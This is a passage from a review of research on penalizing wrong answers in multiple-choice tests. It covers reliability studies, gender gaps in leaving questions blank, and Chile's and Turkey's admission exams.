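These models don't support one penalty for all exams. An examiner who mainly wants to avoid disadvantaging cautious candidates has good reason to choose number-right scoring, whatever its effect on noise. If the aim is the smallest total error, encouraging candidates somewhat to leave blanks helps on a short test but does harm on a very long one. If the exam only separates passes from failures, a penalty is useful when candidates know some answers well and others not at all, provided they can tell which is which. It is of little use when they are equally unsure about everything.

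*A theoretical formalization of the probability of solving multiple-choice tests* compares scoring rules for a rational candidate who can identify some of the right options and some of the wrong ones. It defines the best rule as the one that makes scores rise linearly with ability, and finds that the best rule depends on how ability is distributed among the candidates. For most purposes, a single penalty for errors seemed to do as well as more elaborate schemes that give partial credit.

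The classical penalty only cancels the average gain from blind guessing. This does not guarantee the most accurate scores or the fewest wrong decisions about who passes. To improve on it, an examiner needs to know how often candidates would have been right on the questions they left blank, and how often they are wrong when they feel certain. Both rates are assumptions in the models, and the results change with them.

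## Measurement studies: does formula scoring make scores more reliable or valid?

Researchers can ask candidates to go back and answer the questions they left blank, then measure how often they are right. If the success rate is no better than chance, the classical penalty removes luck from the scores without hiding any knowledge. If it is clearly better, cautious candidates lose marks they deserve because of the penalty. Testing specialists have argued over this rate since the 1970s.

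### Lord's case for the formula

The modern defence of formula scoring comes from Frederic Lord, a psychometrician at the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which developed the SAT. Lord (1962), in *Formula Scoring and Validity*, calculated how much validity a test loses through random guessing and how much of it the formula might restore. Dropping the formula usually lowers the correlation between test scores and what they are meant to predict only slightly, but the same loss can look much larger when expressed as an equivalent change in the number of questions on the test.

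Suppose a 60-question test has a reliability of 0.80 and a correlation of 0.54 with later grades, and formula scoring raises the reliability to 0.84. The correlation with grades then rises only to 0.55. To get the same improvement by adding questions, the examiner would need 79, about 31 percent more.

Whether the formula achieves anything like this depends on which questions people leave blank. In 1974 Lord dropped the old assumption that candidates either know an answer or guess at random, and proposed a weaker one. *A test of Frederic Lord's premise relative to formula scoring*, a 1988 Virginia Tech dissertation, states it this way: under formula scoring, candidates omit only those questions on which they would otherwise guess at random. They can have partial knowledge of other questions, or be wrong about them, as long as they answer them.

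If candidates would only be guessing at random on the questions they leave blank, the formula score is the better measure. On a 40-question test with four options per question, a candidate who gets 22 right and 6 wrong and leaves 12 blank has a formula score of 22 − 6/3, or 20. Under number-right scoring, the same candidate guesses on those 12 questions and gets 3 right on average, for a total of 25. That converts to (4 × 25 − 40)/3 on the formula scale, which is also 20.

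So the two rules agree on average, but 12 guesses do not always produce exactly 3 right answers. With O blanks and C options, luck typically moves the converted number-right score up or down by √(O/(C − 1)) marks, which is 2 marks here. The formula score is not affected by this extra luck, which is why Lord could prove that it estimates ability better.

Andrà and Magnano (2011), in *Multiple-choice math tests*, draw the opposite conclusion from the same assumption. If candidates behave as Lord described, they argue, formula scoring is pointless, because it only rescales everyone's expected score. Frary gives the general relation for a test of N questions:

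expected formula score = (C × expected number-right score − N)/(C − 1)

This is the same straight-line conversion that applies when nobody leaves a blank. Frary points out that it also holds, on average, for people who leave blanks, if they answer whenever they can eliminate an option under formula scoring and answer every question under number-right scoring. It even holds for people who guess blindly despite advice not to. Frary concludes that formula scores cannot provide basically different information about ability.

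Both arguments can be right, because this one is about average scores and Lord's is about random variation around them. In that case, the formula only reduces noise modestly. A bigger problem arises if Lord's assumption is false. Someone who omits a question they would answer correctly with probability p loses (pC − 1)/(C − 1) marks on average, and the total loss grows with every such blank. No conversion can correct for this loss, because two people with the same knowledge may leave different numbers of blanks.

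### Are omitted questions blind guesses?

Lord called for empirical tests, and several followed. In *An Empirical Test of Lord's Theoretical Results regarding Formula Scoring*, Cross and Frary (1977) had a single group of people answer, under number-right instructions, the questions they had omitted under formula scoring. They did better than chance. Their gains were related to their personalities, which suggests that they differed in timidity and not just in knowledge.

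Rowley and Traub reached a similar result in the same year. Their data suggested that people who believe they know nothing about a question can still beat chance on it. They added that even a few people with such faulty judgment are a problem, because the test puts them at an unfair disadvantage and their scores partly measure something other than what the examiner intended.

William Angoff and William Schrader at ETS came to the opposite conclusion. They compared large, equivalent groups who took the same test under different instructions, instead of asking people to go back and answer questions they had left blank. The tests included the verbal section of the SAT, a College Board chemistry test and the GMAT, a business school admission test.

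The researchers could calculate a formula score for both groups, regardless of their instructions. If people omit questions they could partly answer, the group told to answer everything should have a higher formula score. Angoff and Schrader's original report, *A Study of Alternative Methods for Equating Rights Scores to Formula Scores* (1981), found that the scores were directly comparable. Their 1984 article, *A Study of Hypotheses Basic to the Use of Rights and Formula Scores*, concluded that there was no reason to expect people to beat chance on the questions they had omitted.

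Mark Albanese reanalysed the data in 1986 and estimated that success on omitted questions had been above chance after all in one phase of the study. Albanese also objected to the use of volunteers. In *A Rejoinder to Albanese, 'The Correction for Guessing'*, Angoff and Schrader (1986) replied that excluding volunteers would end virtually all experiments, and that Albanese's index had serious statistical flaws and gave uninterpretable results in small samples. They stood by their conclusion that formula scores are "essentially invariant under different testing directions".

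The two kinds of study conflict less than they seem to, because a modest effect on omitted questions barely changes a group's average score. Suppose people leave 8 questions blank on an 80-question test with five options per question, and would get 25 percent of them right instead of the 20 percent expected by chance. Answering them would raise the average formula score by only half a mark. If individual scores typically vary by 15 marks, two groups of 2,000 people would often differ by that much by chance. However, people who return to a question get a second look at it, which may improve their success rate and make their decision to leave it blank seem more cautious than it was.

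In *Does Guessing Really Help?*, Angoff (1987) used an SAT verbal test made up of three parallel half-hour sections. For two samples of students, Angoff counted how many questions each person attempted on one section, took the formula score from another, and used the third to estimate ability. Among students of similar ability, the correlation between the number of questions attempted and the formula score was close to zero. Angoff concluded that formula scoring did not put reluctant guessers at a disadvantage.

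This is good evidence that guessing more was not a reliable way to raise an SAT score, but some students may still have lost marks by being cautious. Some students beat chance when they guess, while others are misinformed and do worse than chance, so the correlation can be near zero even if guessing helps the first group and hurts the second. Frary notes that a misinformed student who is reluctant to guess has an undeserved advantage over one who follows the instructions and guesses, which is no fairer than the opposite case.

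### The Maastricht study

*The effect of a 'don't know' option on test scores* (Muijtjens, van Mameren and colleagues, 1999) tested this more directly with medical students at Maastricht University in the Netherlands. It used two true-false end-of-module exams, one in the second year and one in the third. Students first answered each question with "true", "false" or "don't know", then replaced every "don't know" with "true" or "false". Each student therefore had both a formula score and a number-right score on the same questions.

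Blind guessing would have gotten 50 percent of the "don't know" questions right. The students beat this by 4.5 percentage points on one exam and 5.9 on the other, so they knew only a little about these questions.

If an error costs a full mark, an answer with a 54.5 percent chance of being right is worth 0.09 marks on average, and one with a 55.9 percent chance is worth about 0.12. Students' whole-test scores (right minus wrong, as a percentage of the maximum) rose by 2.5 points on one exam and 3.4 on the other once they had answered every question. These figures imply that they had originally marked "don't know" on somewhat more than a quarter of the questions.

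The typical spread of scores between students was 11 points, so the average loss was about 23 percent of that spread on one exam and 31 percent on the other. The loss could change students' ranking because those who had marked "don't know" more readily lost more, and someone who had answered everything lost nothing.

Formula scoring nevertheless gave the more reliable scores, and the difference was not trivial.

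| | Reliability, formula scoring | Reliability, number-right scoring | Extra questions needed to close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First exam | 0.72 | 0.66 | 32% |
| Second exam | 0.74 | 0.66 | 47% |
| First exam, core questions only | 0.81 | 0.77 | 27% |
| Second exam, core questions only | 0.75 | 0.70 | 29% |

The last column applies the standard formula for the effect of test length on reliability. The gap was smaller on questions close to the core content of the module, presumably because students knew more of the answers and needed to guess less. Muijtjens and colleagues left the choice between the two methods open because number-right scoring was less biased and formula scoring was more reliable. Ravesloot, Van der Schaaf and colleagues (2015) report in *The don't know option in progress testing* that one later paper used the study to recommend against formula scoring in medical schools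 and another used it to recommend formula scoring.

### Why reliability can rise without better measurement

A biased score can be more reliable because reliability measures only whether a test gives consistent results, and a test-taker's caution tends to be consistent. Someone who avoids risk on the odd-numbered questions will probably also avoid it on the even-numbered ones. The penalty lowers that person's score on both halves, so the halves agree.

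Suppose that under number-right scoring, differences in knowledge account for 60 percent of the variance in scores and luck for the other 40 percent. The reliability of the scores, or how repeatable they are, is then 0.60. A penalty for wrong answers reduces luck's share to 30 percent, but differences in caution now account for 10 percent. Reliability rises to 0.70, but the scores are no better a measure of knowledge, which still accounts for 60 percent of the variance.

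They may also have become less fair, because good and bad luck tend to even out over several exams, but a cautious student loses marks on every one.

Ravesloot and colleagues tried to separate the two effects in an experiment with 337 radiology residents, nearly all of those training in the Netherlands. Each resident took 100 true-false questions with a "don't know" option and a penalty, and then 100 comparable questions with number-right scoring. The researchers randomly assigned the residents to two groups so that each set of questions appeared under both rules.

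Formula scoring was again more reliable, with an average of 0.74 against 0.62. It did better in nine of ten comparisons between groups at the same stage of training. In those nine, the number-right test would have needed between 33 and 230 extra questions to catch up. (Everyone took the number-right half second, so tiredness may have contributed.)

The researchers looked for bias by examining what predicted a resident's formula score. After they allowed for length of training, gender and test version, the number-right score explained another 27 percent of the variance. Use of "don't know" explained a further 8 percent, which they attributed largely to differences in willingness to take risks.

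That estimate of the effect of caution is probably too high. Among residents with the same number-right score, marking "don't know" on 10 more questions out of 100 was associated with a formula score about 4 points lower for men and 2.5 points lower for women. For caution alone to lower scores that much, the residents would have had to get between 63 and 70 percent of their skipped questions right if they had answered them. They got only about 66 percent right on the whole number-right half, and the questions they skipped were presumably harder than average. More likely, some of the "don't know" answers reflected ignorance that the number-right score didn't capture, because one short test measures knowledge imprecisely.

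*The Effect of the Question Mark Option in Progress Testing* (van Wijk, Donkers and colleagues, 2025) has better data on this point. It compares the results of 5,914 students at Dutch medical schools who took both a formula-scored test and the computer-adaptive test that replaced it. The adaptive test chooses harder or easier questions depending on a student's earlier answers and does not allow blanks.

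Among students with the same formula score, those who had left more questions blank generally did better on the new test. In the first year, students with one standard deviation more blanks scored about 0.47 standard deviations higher on average. The difference fell steadily to 0.22 in the fifth year. One would expect this pattern if the old test had underestimated cautious students.

Imprecise measurement explains this result less easily than it explains the radiology result. Students who know less tend to leave more blanks, so an imprecise formula score would make students who often leave blanks look weaker on the second test, not stronger. But the tests differed in other ways besides scoring. Students could move freely between questions on only one of them, and they took most of the tests at different times.

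When van Wijk and colleagues divided the fifth-year students into four clusters, however, students who left more blanks mostly had worse results within each cluster. They suggest that experienced students may have used blanks strategically to hide gaps in their knowledge. But the clusters were based partly on the adaptive-test scores, and grouping people by the outcome being explained can distort or reverse a trend, so the result for all fifth-year students together is more trustworthy.

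### Studies that find no gain in reliability

Formula scoring does not always produce more reliable scores. Cecilio-Fernandes, Medema and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of formula and number-right scoring in undergraduate medical training*, gave 298 Dutch medical students two 100-question tests, one under each scoring rule. Number-right scoring was more reliable on both sets of questions (0.80 against 0.73, and 0.82 against 0.77). About three times as many questions had odd results under formula scoring. For example, the students who got a question wrong might be more able on average than those who got it right.

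The method of analysis may partly explain this. The researchers used a Rasch model, a simple form of item response theory. For the formula-scored tests, they ranked the possible outcomes, with a right answer first, "don't know" second and errors last. This ranking keeps the order of the outcomes but not the size of the penalties, so the reliability they report is not that of an ordinary formula score. The result gives reason to doubt that formula scoring always helps, but it does not cancel out the findings from Maastricht and the radiology experiment.

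Frary suggests two reasons why the studies disagree. If candidates know at least something about most questions, they will guess about as often under either rule, so the penalty removes little luck from their scores. The same is true if they know nothing but guess anyway. In a simulation of moderately difficult tests without time pressure, Frary found that formula scoring had no discernible advantage in reliability or validity.

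The subject of the test also matters. Andrà and Magnano studied entrance tests at the University of Turin, where students knew that a wrong answer would score no lower than a blank. They compared two statistical models: one in which weak students have almost no chance of getting a hard question right, and one in which everyone has at least a 25 percent chance, the same as from guessing blindly among four options.

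For vocabulary and grammar, allowing for guessing raised the estimated reliability from 0.957 to 0.979. For mathematics it lowered the estimate, from 0.954 to 0.944 on one test and from 0.930 to 0.915 on another. Wrong options in mathematics often match common mistakes, so a student who cannot solve a problem may arrive at one of them instead of choosing at random, which leaves little blind guessing for a penalty to correct.

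### Where formula scoring has the best case

Frary reviewed the evidence up to 1988 and judged both the benefits and the harms of formula scoring to be generally "minimal", but was certain that it hurts some test-takers. Some are timid or overestimate the penalty, and others spend so long deciding whether to guess that they do not finish the test. Frary therefore advised against formula scoring for most classroom tests and professional licensing exams, where few candidates should face many questions they know nothing about.

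Bar-Hillel and colleagues went further in the 2005 version of their paper and called formula scoring "dominated", meaning that number-right scoring is the better choice whatever the examiner's circumstances. They think formula scoring has survived because test-makers, test-takers and coaches share the same mistaken intuitions about guessing.

The measurement studies support a somewhat weaker verdict. Number-right scoring removes the incentive to leave blanks, but it can make scores depend a good deal more on luck, and in the radiology experiment the difference in reliability between the two methods was large. Some candidates also still leave blanks under number-right scoring. Andrà and Magnano cite figures from 1984, shortly after the GRE, an American admission test for graduate schools, switched to it. Only 44 percent of candidates answered every question, and 5 percent left at least 20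 blank.

A penalty is most justified on a test where many people cannot eliminate even one option on many questions. Frary's main example is a test of speed. Suppose someone answers 60 of 100 four-option questions correctly before time runs out. Under number-right scoring, they should fill in the other 40 at random in the last few seconds, which adds 10 marks on average but could easily add 7 or 13. Someone equally fast who does not think to do this gets 60. Formula scoring removes the average gain from guessing, so leaving the last 40 questions blank does not lower a candidate's expected score.

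Frary's other example is a very hard test with a low pass mark, such as some qualifying exams for jobs. If the pass mark is 35 out of 100 on a four-option test, someone who knows only 10 answers and guesses the rest has about a 31 percent chance of passing under number-right scoring. With a penalty and an equivalent pass mark of 13⅓, the same person fails if they leave the other 90 questions blank, but still has about a 31 percent chance if they guess on all of them. Guessing is their only way to pass, so the penalty works here only if people follow instructions against their own interest.

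The argument applies better to medical progress tests, which are set at the level expected of graduates but taken by students in every year. Ravesloot and colleagues report that first-year radiology residents marked "don't know" on an average of 60 percent of the questions, and that first-year students at another medical school answered only about 20 percent. Making them all guess the rest would add a lot of luck to their scores. But examiners can also reduce the effect of luck without penalizing wrong answers, by combining the results of several tests or adding questions.

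Ravesloot and colleagues also defend formula scoring on the grounds that doctors should recognize when they don't know something and not guess, so an examiner may want the score to reflect self-assessment as well as knowledge. On that view, some of what the other studies count as bias is part of what the test should measure. This argument justifies rewarding students who can tell what they know from what they don't, but not taking marks from students who judge their chances correctly but dislike risk. A formula score cannot be used to separate poor self-assessment from dislike of risk.

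## Experiments on who leaves questions blank

Experiments can help distinguish poor self-assessment from dislike of risk, because researchers can change the scoring rule and measure confidence and attitude to risk separately. Most of these experiments compare women with men. *Brave Boys and Play-It-Safe Girls* (Iriberri and Rey-Biel, 2019) cites many studies in which women are on average more averse to risk and less confident than men. If that is also true in exams, a penalty for wrong answers could lower women's scores even when they know as much as men.

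In most of the experiments, women left more questions blank than men when a wrong answer scored lower than a blank. The results differ on whether this lowers women's scores.

### A history test with and without a penalty

In *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess*, Baldiga (2014) gave 406 men and women in the Boston area a test of practice questions from the SAT II history exams. Some participants lost marks for wrong answers and others did not. Everyone answered every question when there was no penalty, but women answered significantly fewer questions than men when there was one.

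The women were willing to guess when wrong answers carried no penalty, so a general distaste for guessing cannot explain the gap. They also knew as much history as the men and were equally confident. Differences in risk preferences explained less than half of the gap. The rest has no known cause, though loss aversion is one candidate. Baldiga also made it more obvious to some participants that they were being evaluated, but this did not change the gap.

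Among Baldiga's volunteers with the same knowledge, those who skipped questions scored significantly worse. But Angoff had found almost no relationship between attempting more questions and scoring higher among SAT candidates of similar ability. The SAT candidates may have prepared for the scoring rule and left blank only the questions they had no idea about. Baldiga's volunteers had no college place at stake, so they had less reason to work out the best strategy.

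### A mathematics contest with a point for each blank

Iriberri and Rey-Biel studied people who had more reason to care about their scores. They worked with the organizers of an annual mathematics contest in Madrid for pupils aged 10 to 17. They analysed 9,906 tests from 2016 to 2018, about a third taken by girls. Each test had 25 questions with five options, and a right answer always earned five points. On the first 13 questions, blanks and errors both earned zero. On the last 12, a blank earned one point, which is what a blind guess earns on average.

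| | Boys | Girls |
|---|---|---|
| Blanks, first 13 questions (no credit) | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| Blanks, last 12 questions (one point each) | 4.51 | 5.40 |
| Score on the first 13 questions, out of 65 | 29.5 | 26.5 |
| Score on the last 12 questions, out of 60 | 23.3 | 20.7 |

Girls left more blanks on both parts, but the gap was much larger when blanks earned a point. Measured against the spread of results, it was 0.17 standard deviations on the first part and a further 0.14 on the second. The girls' deficit in scores also grew, by about 0.05 standard deviations. They ranked about 51 places behind the boys on the first part and about 10 places further behind on the second, in rankings of up to about a thousand contestants. (The estimate of 10 places is only marginally significant.)

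The harm looks smaller in the table's averages. Girls were 3.0 points behind over the 13 questions in the first part and 2.6 points behind over the 12 in the second, where blanks earned credit. That is 0.23 and 0.22 points per question, so the gap in points did not grow. But scores were closer together on the second part, so a gap of the same size could move girls down more places in the ranking.

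The part with credit for blanks always came second, which raises the possibility that girls tired sooner than boys. Iriberri and Rey-Biel checked this using the contests of 2013 to 2015, when blanks earned a point on all 25 questions. Girls did not fall further behind in the second half of those tests, and in 2015 they did somewhat better there.

The extra gap in blanks came mainly from pupils who did well on the first part. Among them it was 0.26 standard deviations, while among weaker pupils it was not statistically significant. One likely reason is that strong pupils have partial knowledge of more questions, so they face more close decisions about whether to answer. The extra gap also seemed to grow with age, from 0.02 standard deviations among 10- and 11-year-olds to 0.24 among 16- and 17-year-olds, but the evidence for this is weak.

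Penalties for wrong answers deter risk-averse people more than credits for blanks do, so Iriberri and Rey-Biel regard their rule as mild and expect penalties to be less favourable to girls.

### Do the extra blanks lower women's scores?

For *Gender Differences in Academic Performance*, Funk and Perrone (2016) designed a microeconomics final exam for more than 500 undergraduates at a Spanish university. One part had penalties for wrong answers and the other did not, and they randomly varied which questions carried the penalty. Women outscored men on both parts, and their lead was larger on the part with penalties. Risk aversion affected which questions students answered but not their overall scores. Ability mattered more, since strong students did relatively better under the penalty and were more likely to be women.

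Part of the larger lead could come from the scoring arithmetic, depending on how the researchers scaled the scores. Formula scoring stretches the scale, so it widens any existing lead, whether women or men are ahead. On a four-option test where no one leaves a question blank, a lead of 5 percentage points becomes 6.7.

Stretching explains little of the opposite result from Johannesburg. The economics department at the University of the Witwatersrand stopped penalizing wrong answers in 2013, and *Who's Afraid of the Big Bad Wolf?* (Hartford and Spearman, 2014) compared 1,111 first-year students from 2012 with 1,339 from 2013. Men outscored women by 3.4 percentage points with the penalty and by 1.2 points without it. If the department used the classical penalty for five options, stretching would widen a 1.2-point lead to only 1.5 points.

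But this was a policy change, not a randomized experiment, so the two years also differed in their students and test questions. The 2013 students also told the researchers that they felt less pressure to study when there was no penalty. If this affected men and women differently, guessing would not explain the entire change in the gap.

The penalty seemed to hurt the highest-scoring women most. It was associated with a loss of 7.5 points for women relative to men at the 90th percentile of scores and 1.5 points at the 25th, though the 1.5-point loss was not statistically significant. When Hartford and Spearman controlled for other characteristics, including school marks in mathematics and English, the average effect remained but the difference between strong and weak students disappeared. They think the difference disappeared because school marks are closely related to gender, which makes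 the two hard to separate. They may be right, but their finding about top students is still less certain than their finding about the average.

*The Gender-bias Effect of Test Scoring and Framing* (Espinosa and Gardeazabal, 2020) reports another field experiment, in which women omitted more questions than men under formula scoring, got fewer right and received lower grades. The difference in grades was again concentrated among high scores.

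In *Gender differences in multiple-choice questions and the risk of losing points*, Riukula found a disadvantage for women in microeconomics too, so subject alone cannot explain the disagreement. The data came from a Finnish university course with two exams a year. Among students who had done equally well on the first exam, women omitted more multiple-choice questions on the second and earned fewer points. However, there was no exam without a penalty for comparison.

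A better explanation is that how many marks a person loses by leaving a blank depends heavily on what they know. Suppose women leave two more blanks than men on a four-option exam with formula scoring. On average, they lose nothing if they have no idea about those questions, but 0.67 marks in total if they could have eliminated two wrong options on each. Knowing the answer to one more question would more than make up for that loss. So women can leave more blanks and still outscore men, as they may have done in Funk and Perrone's exam, where they were the stronger group.

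The effect of leaving questions blank also depends on the size of the penalty. If each error loses a full mark, those two blanks don't change the expected score when two options remain, and raise it by 0.67 marks when three remain. Under a harsh enough penalty, the more cautious group may score higher. Iriberri and Rey-Biel say it is an open question whether the gender difference would shrink, grow or reverse if the marks for errors and blanks were much further apart.

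A change in the Spanish exam that medical graduates take to qualify for specialist training gives some evidence on smaller differences. In 2015, the organizers reduced the number of options per question from five to four. Since each error lost a third of a mark, this cut the average loss from a blind guess from 1/15 of a mark to zero. Candidates answered nine more questions on average than in 2014, according to Women in Academia Report's *Research Examines How Men and Women Differ in Answering Multiple-Choice Test Questions* (2024).

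In the study behind that report, *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess Revisited*, Díez-Rituerto, Gardeazabal and colleagues (2024) found that women answered fewer questions than men. The change removed this difference only among candidates who answered most of the questions. High stakes and years of training therefore do not always eliminate the gap. The gap varies by subject, at least on Turkey's college admission test, where Atwater and Saygin (2020) found that women skipped significantly more questions than men in the quantitative tracks.

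### Risk aversion, confidence and misread instructions

Iriberri and Rey-Biel gave contestants a questionnaire right after the 2017 and 2018 tests to try to find the cause of the extra blanks. Girls agreed less strongly than boys that they were good at mathematics, although their average school grade was slightly higher (8.55 out of 10 against 8.32). But controlling for confidence hardly changed the gap in blanks. Both sexes left blanks even though they overestimated how many questions they had answered correctly, by almost four on average.

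Adjusting for attitude to risk, by contrast, made the extra gap statistically insignificant, and Iriberri and Rey-Biel conclude that risk aversion is the main cause. Their evidence is weaker than it seems because of how they measured attitude to risk. They asked contestants when they had chosen to answer a question if leaving it blank earned a point, with options ranging from "when I was absolutely sure" to "always". This is close to asking how readily they left blanks, so the answers would predict blanks whatever the reason for them. The researchers acknowledge that confidence could also affect the answers. Among the stronger pupils, some of the gap remained even after adjusting for attitude to risk.

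Baldiga's result is therefore better evidence of how much risk aversion matters, at least in a laboratory. Both studies indicate that confidence is not the main cause. Confidence could still matter in other exams, because the men and women in Baldiga's study did not differ in confidence and the contest attracted pupils who were unusually good at mathematics.

Running out of time does not explain the contest results either. If girls had been short of time, the gap should have been larger on the later questions, but it was about the same on questions 14 to 19 as on questions 20 to 25. Longer exams might not help women anyway. *Do Time-Constraints Matter?* (Ozer, Krishna and Akyol, 2025) found in an exam experiment that extra time benefited men more than women.

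The wording of a scoring rule can matter even when the marks stay the same. Espinosa and Gardeazabal found that gender differences depended strongly on how they framed the rule, so ordinary risk aversion cannot fully explain those differences. A related experiment, *The Value of Choice* (2019), let groups of students choose between two equivalent scoring rules. The results suggest that a choice could raise scores, especially for women, although students needed to learn how to choose.

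Some people also leave blanks when a guess could only help them. On the first part of the Madrid contest, where this was the case, 20 percent of boys and 26 percent of girls left at least one question unanswered. They may have misread the rules or thought it wrong to guess. Iriberri and Rey-Biel checked whether these pupils were responsible for the gap on the second part, where blanks earned a point, by repeating the analysis using only the tests with no blanks on the first part. Girls still left more blanks than boys on the second part, by about 0.33 standard deviations, so confusion about the rules does not explain the main result.

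Iriberri and Rey-Biel recommend giving blanks and errors the same score, which they consider necessary for a rule to treat both sexes equally. This does not always remove the gender gap. Ceibal, a Uruguayan education organization, uses a competitive online exam to admit young adults to a programming course. The exam has no penalty for wrong answers, but women left more questions blank than men and got lower scores.

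Rosich, Suárez and colleagues, who work at Ceibal, tested two remedies in a randomized trial with 6,094 applicants. The first added a progress bar and a message telling applicants that wrong answers would not lose them points, and removed the topic titles above each block of questions. The second made the same changes and added steps meant to reduce stress. Before the exam, applicants read that the arousal people feel under stress can improve performance, and wrote a few positive sentences about it. Halfway through the exam, they were encouraged to pause and use a calming technique such as deep breathing.

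Both remedies reduced the gap in blanks and the gap in accuracy on the questions people answered. The remedy with stress exercises worked better, cutting the gap in blanks by more than half and almost eliminating the gap in accuracy. Some people may have left questions blank at first because they feared losing marks, even though wrong answers carried no penalty. The trial cannot show how many blanks this explains, because no group received only the message about wrong answers. The stress exercises also appeared in only one of the seven versions of the exam. Ceibal designed the versions to be equally difficult, but if that one suited women better, the exercises would look more effective than they were.

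## Evidence from real admission exams: Chile, Turkey and others

University applicants have far more reason than laboratory volunteers to learn a scoring rule and practise under it. If a penalty still lowers women's scores in a national admission exam, unfamiliarity with the rule is unlikely to be the cause. The most direct evidence comes from Chile, which removed its penalty, so researchers could compare candidates before and after the change. Turkish candidates faced a penalty in every year studied, so researchers had to infer their caution from their marks.

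### How Chile dropped the penalty

Chile's former university entrance exam, the Prueba de Selección Universitaria (PSU), had separate tests in language, mathematics, social science and science. Every four wrong answers cancelled one right answer, the classical penalty for questions with five options.

In 2013 the company Pearson audited the exam and made 124 suggestions, one of which was to end the penalty. According to Fundación Jaime Guzmán (2018), a Chilean foundation, the audit's more serious criticisms were that the exam reflected inequality between schools, that its questions were not equivalent from year to year, and that it predicted results less well than other measures.

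The decision belonged to the Council of Rectors of Chilean Universities (CRUCH). *Principales conclusiones de los informes* (2017), a summary by the Council's journalist Katerinne Pavez, describes the advice the rectors received. A technical advisory committee supported ending the penalty but complained that many of Pearson's ideas came from the American system and ignored Chilean conditions. DEMRE, the University of Chile department that runs the exam, called the penalty a matter of international debate and left the choice to the rectors.

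A mistake in December 2013 gave an early sign of how students would respond without a penalty. At one test site in San Bernardo, the instructions for the language test wrongly told 439 students that errors would not lose marks. CRUCH reported in *Language Test will be corrected without discount for incorrect questions* that these students left significantly fewer questions blank. It compared them with past results for the site and the district, and with two classrooms at the same school that had the correct instructions.

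CRUCH marked the 439 tests without the penalty to put these students "on equal footing" with everyone else, but this may have given them an advantage. Without a penalty, a student who guesses blindly on 10 five-option questions gains 2 marks on average, while a student in one of the other two classrooms would have gained nothing from the same guesses. Only a separate conversion scale for the 439 students would have removed this advantage.

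The penalty ended for everyone at the next sitting, on 1 and 2 December 2014. Those scores were for admission in 2015, so some accounts date the reform to 2014 and others to 2015. CRUCH's notice to applicants, *Single Public Admission System PSU Essays with curricular adjustments*, said that students would no longer feel pressure over whether to skip a question, and that scores would reflect knowledge and skills without interference from other factors. It also noted that the American ACT had no penalty and that the SAT was about to drop its own.

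When the results came out on 28 December, the admission system's director called the reliability of the tests and the quality of the questions "highly satisfactory", according to CRUCH's *Council of Rectors presents PSU Admission 2015 results*. The announcement included no figures for either, so readers can learn little from it about whether extra guessing had made the scores noisier.

### Women's scores before and after the change

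Coffman and Klinowski (2020), in *The impact of penalties for wrong answers on the gender gap*, used exam data from before and after the reform to see what it did. The basic comparison takes the gap between women and men after the change and subtracts the gap before it:

(women after − men after) − (women before − men before)

If one year's test is harder than another's, both sexes leave more blanks, so the difference in difficulty cancels out when we compare the gap between them. Suppose women leave 12 questions blank and men 9 under the penalty, and women leave 2 and men 1 without it. The gap falls from three questions to one, so the estimated effect of the reform on the gap is −2 questions.

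Coffman and Klinowski found a large gender gap in skipped questions under the penalty, which the reform reduced. The gap in scores also narrowed, but less uniformly, mainly among high-performing candidates and in mathematics, social science and chemistry. Klinowski also reports in a seminar abstract, *The Impact of Penalties for Wrong Answers on the Gender Gap*, that more women reached the top percentiles after the reform.

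The fall in the omission gap is unsurprising. Once wrong answers carry no penalty, almost everyone has a reason to answer everything, and the gap between two groups that leave almost no blanks must be small. The effect on scores is harder to predict, because each remaining blank puts a student at a greater disadvantage than before. Skipping a question instead of guessing blindly made no difference on average under the old PSU rule, but under number-right scoring it loses an average of a fifth of a mark.

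The table shows how many marks women would lose on average by leaving extra questions blank, given the invented figures above. Both columns are converted to the formula-scoring scale.

| Chance of being right on the skipped questions | Loss with the penalty (three extra blanks) | Loss without it (one extra blank) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (no idea) | 0 | 0.25 |
| 30% | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 50% | 1.13 | 0.63 |

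In this example the reform helps women who had a 50 percent chance of being right, makes no difference to those with a 30 percent chance, and slightly hurts those who had no idea. Strong candidates are probably more likely to be right on the questions they skip, which would explain why the Chilean gains were concentrated among them.

When Chile changed its scoring rule in December 2014, the tests in all four areas also followed a revised curriculum for the first time. If the new material suited women better in some subjects, the result would look like an effect of the scoring rule. This possibility is hard to dismiss because the results varied across subjects. The new curriculum is a less convincing explanation for the fall in blanks, because students in San Bernardo also left fewer blanks when only the instructions differed, though CRUCH did not report that result separately for women and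 men.

Universities could also have changed how much the exam counted, which might affect how women and men approached it. According to CRUCH's *Weightings* (2014), about 90 percent of degree programmes gave students' rank in their school the same weight as the year before, so a large change is unlikely, at least for class rank.

The result for high performers also needs some care, because the reform affects the exam scores used to identify them. Women who lost marks through caution before 2014 may have fallen just outside the top group, while similar women fell inside it afterwards. The rise in women's share of the top percentiles avoids this problem, because the change in who reaches the top is the result being measured.

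The penalty was probably not the only thing that held women back on the PSU. *Gender gaps in Mathematics and Language* compared Chilean twins of different sexes, which removes any difference between households. In tenth grade, before the PSU, the twins had taken SIMCE, a national test that has no consequences for students. Men's lead in mathematics was larger on the PSU than on SIMCE, and women went from leading in language on SIMCE to trailing on the PSU. School grades over the same years showed no such shift.

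The twin study attributes this to competition. A penalty could also have contributed in the years when the PSU had one. Competition cannot easily explain why the gap narrowed in December 2014, because it did not end then, but it could well explain why a gap remained.

### Inferring caution from Turkish marks

Akyol, Key and Krishna (2016), in *Hit or Miss?*, had only the final marks of about a tenth of all candidates in the 2002 Turkish entrance exam, the ÖSS. They had no record of which questions each student had skipped and no reform to study. Each of the exam's four tests had 45 questions with five options, and each wrong answer lost a quarter of a mark.

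Their method relies on the fact that you can often tell from a mark whether a student left blanks. A student who answers all 45 questions and gets R right scores 1.25R − 11.25. The possible marks for these students are therefore 1.25 apart, and most marks in between require at least one blank.

| Mark | Right | Wrong | Fewest possible blanks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38.75 | 40 | 5 | 0 |
| 39 | 40 | 4 | 1 |
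| 39.25 | 40 | 3 | 2 |
| 39.5 | 40 | 2 | 3 |
| 39.75 | 40 | 1 | 4 |
| 40 | 41 | 4 | 0 |

If many students answer every question, a graph of the marks will have tall spikes at values such as 38.75 and 40. If most students skip a few questions, the spikes disappear. The spikes were prominent in the social science and Turkish language tests taken by students specializing in social science.

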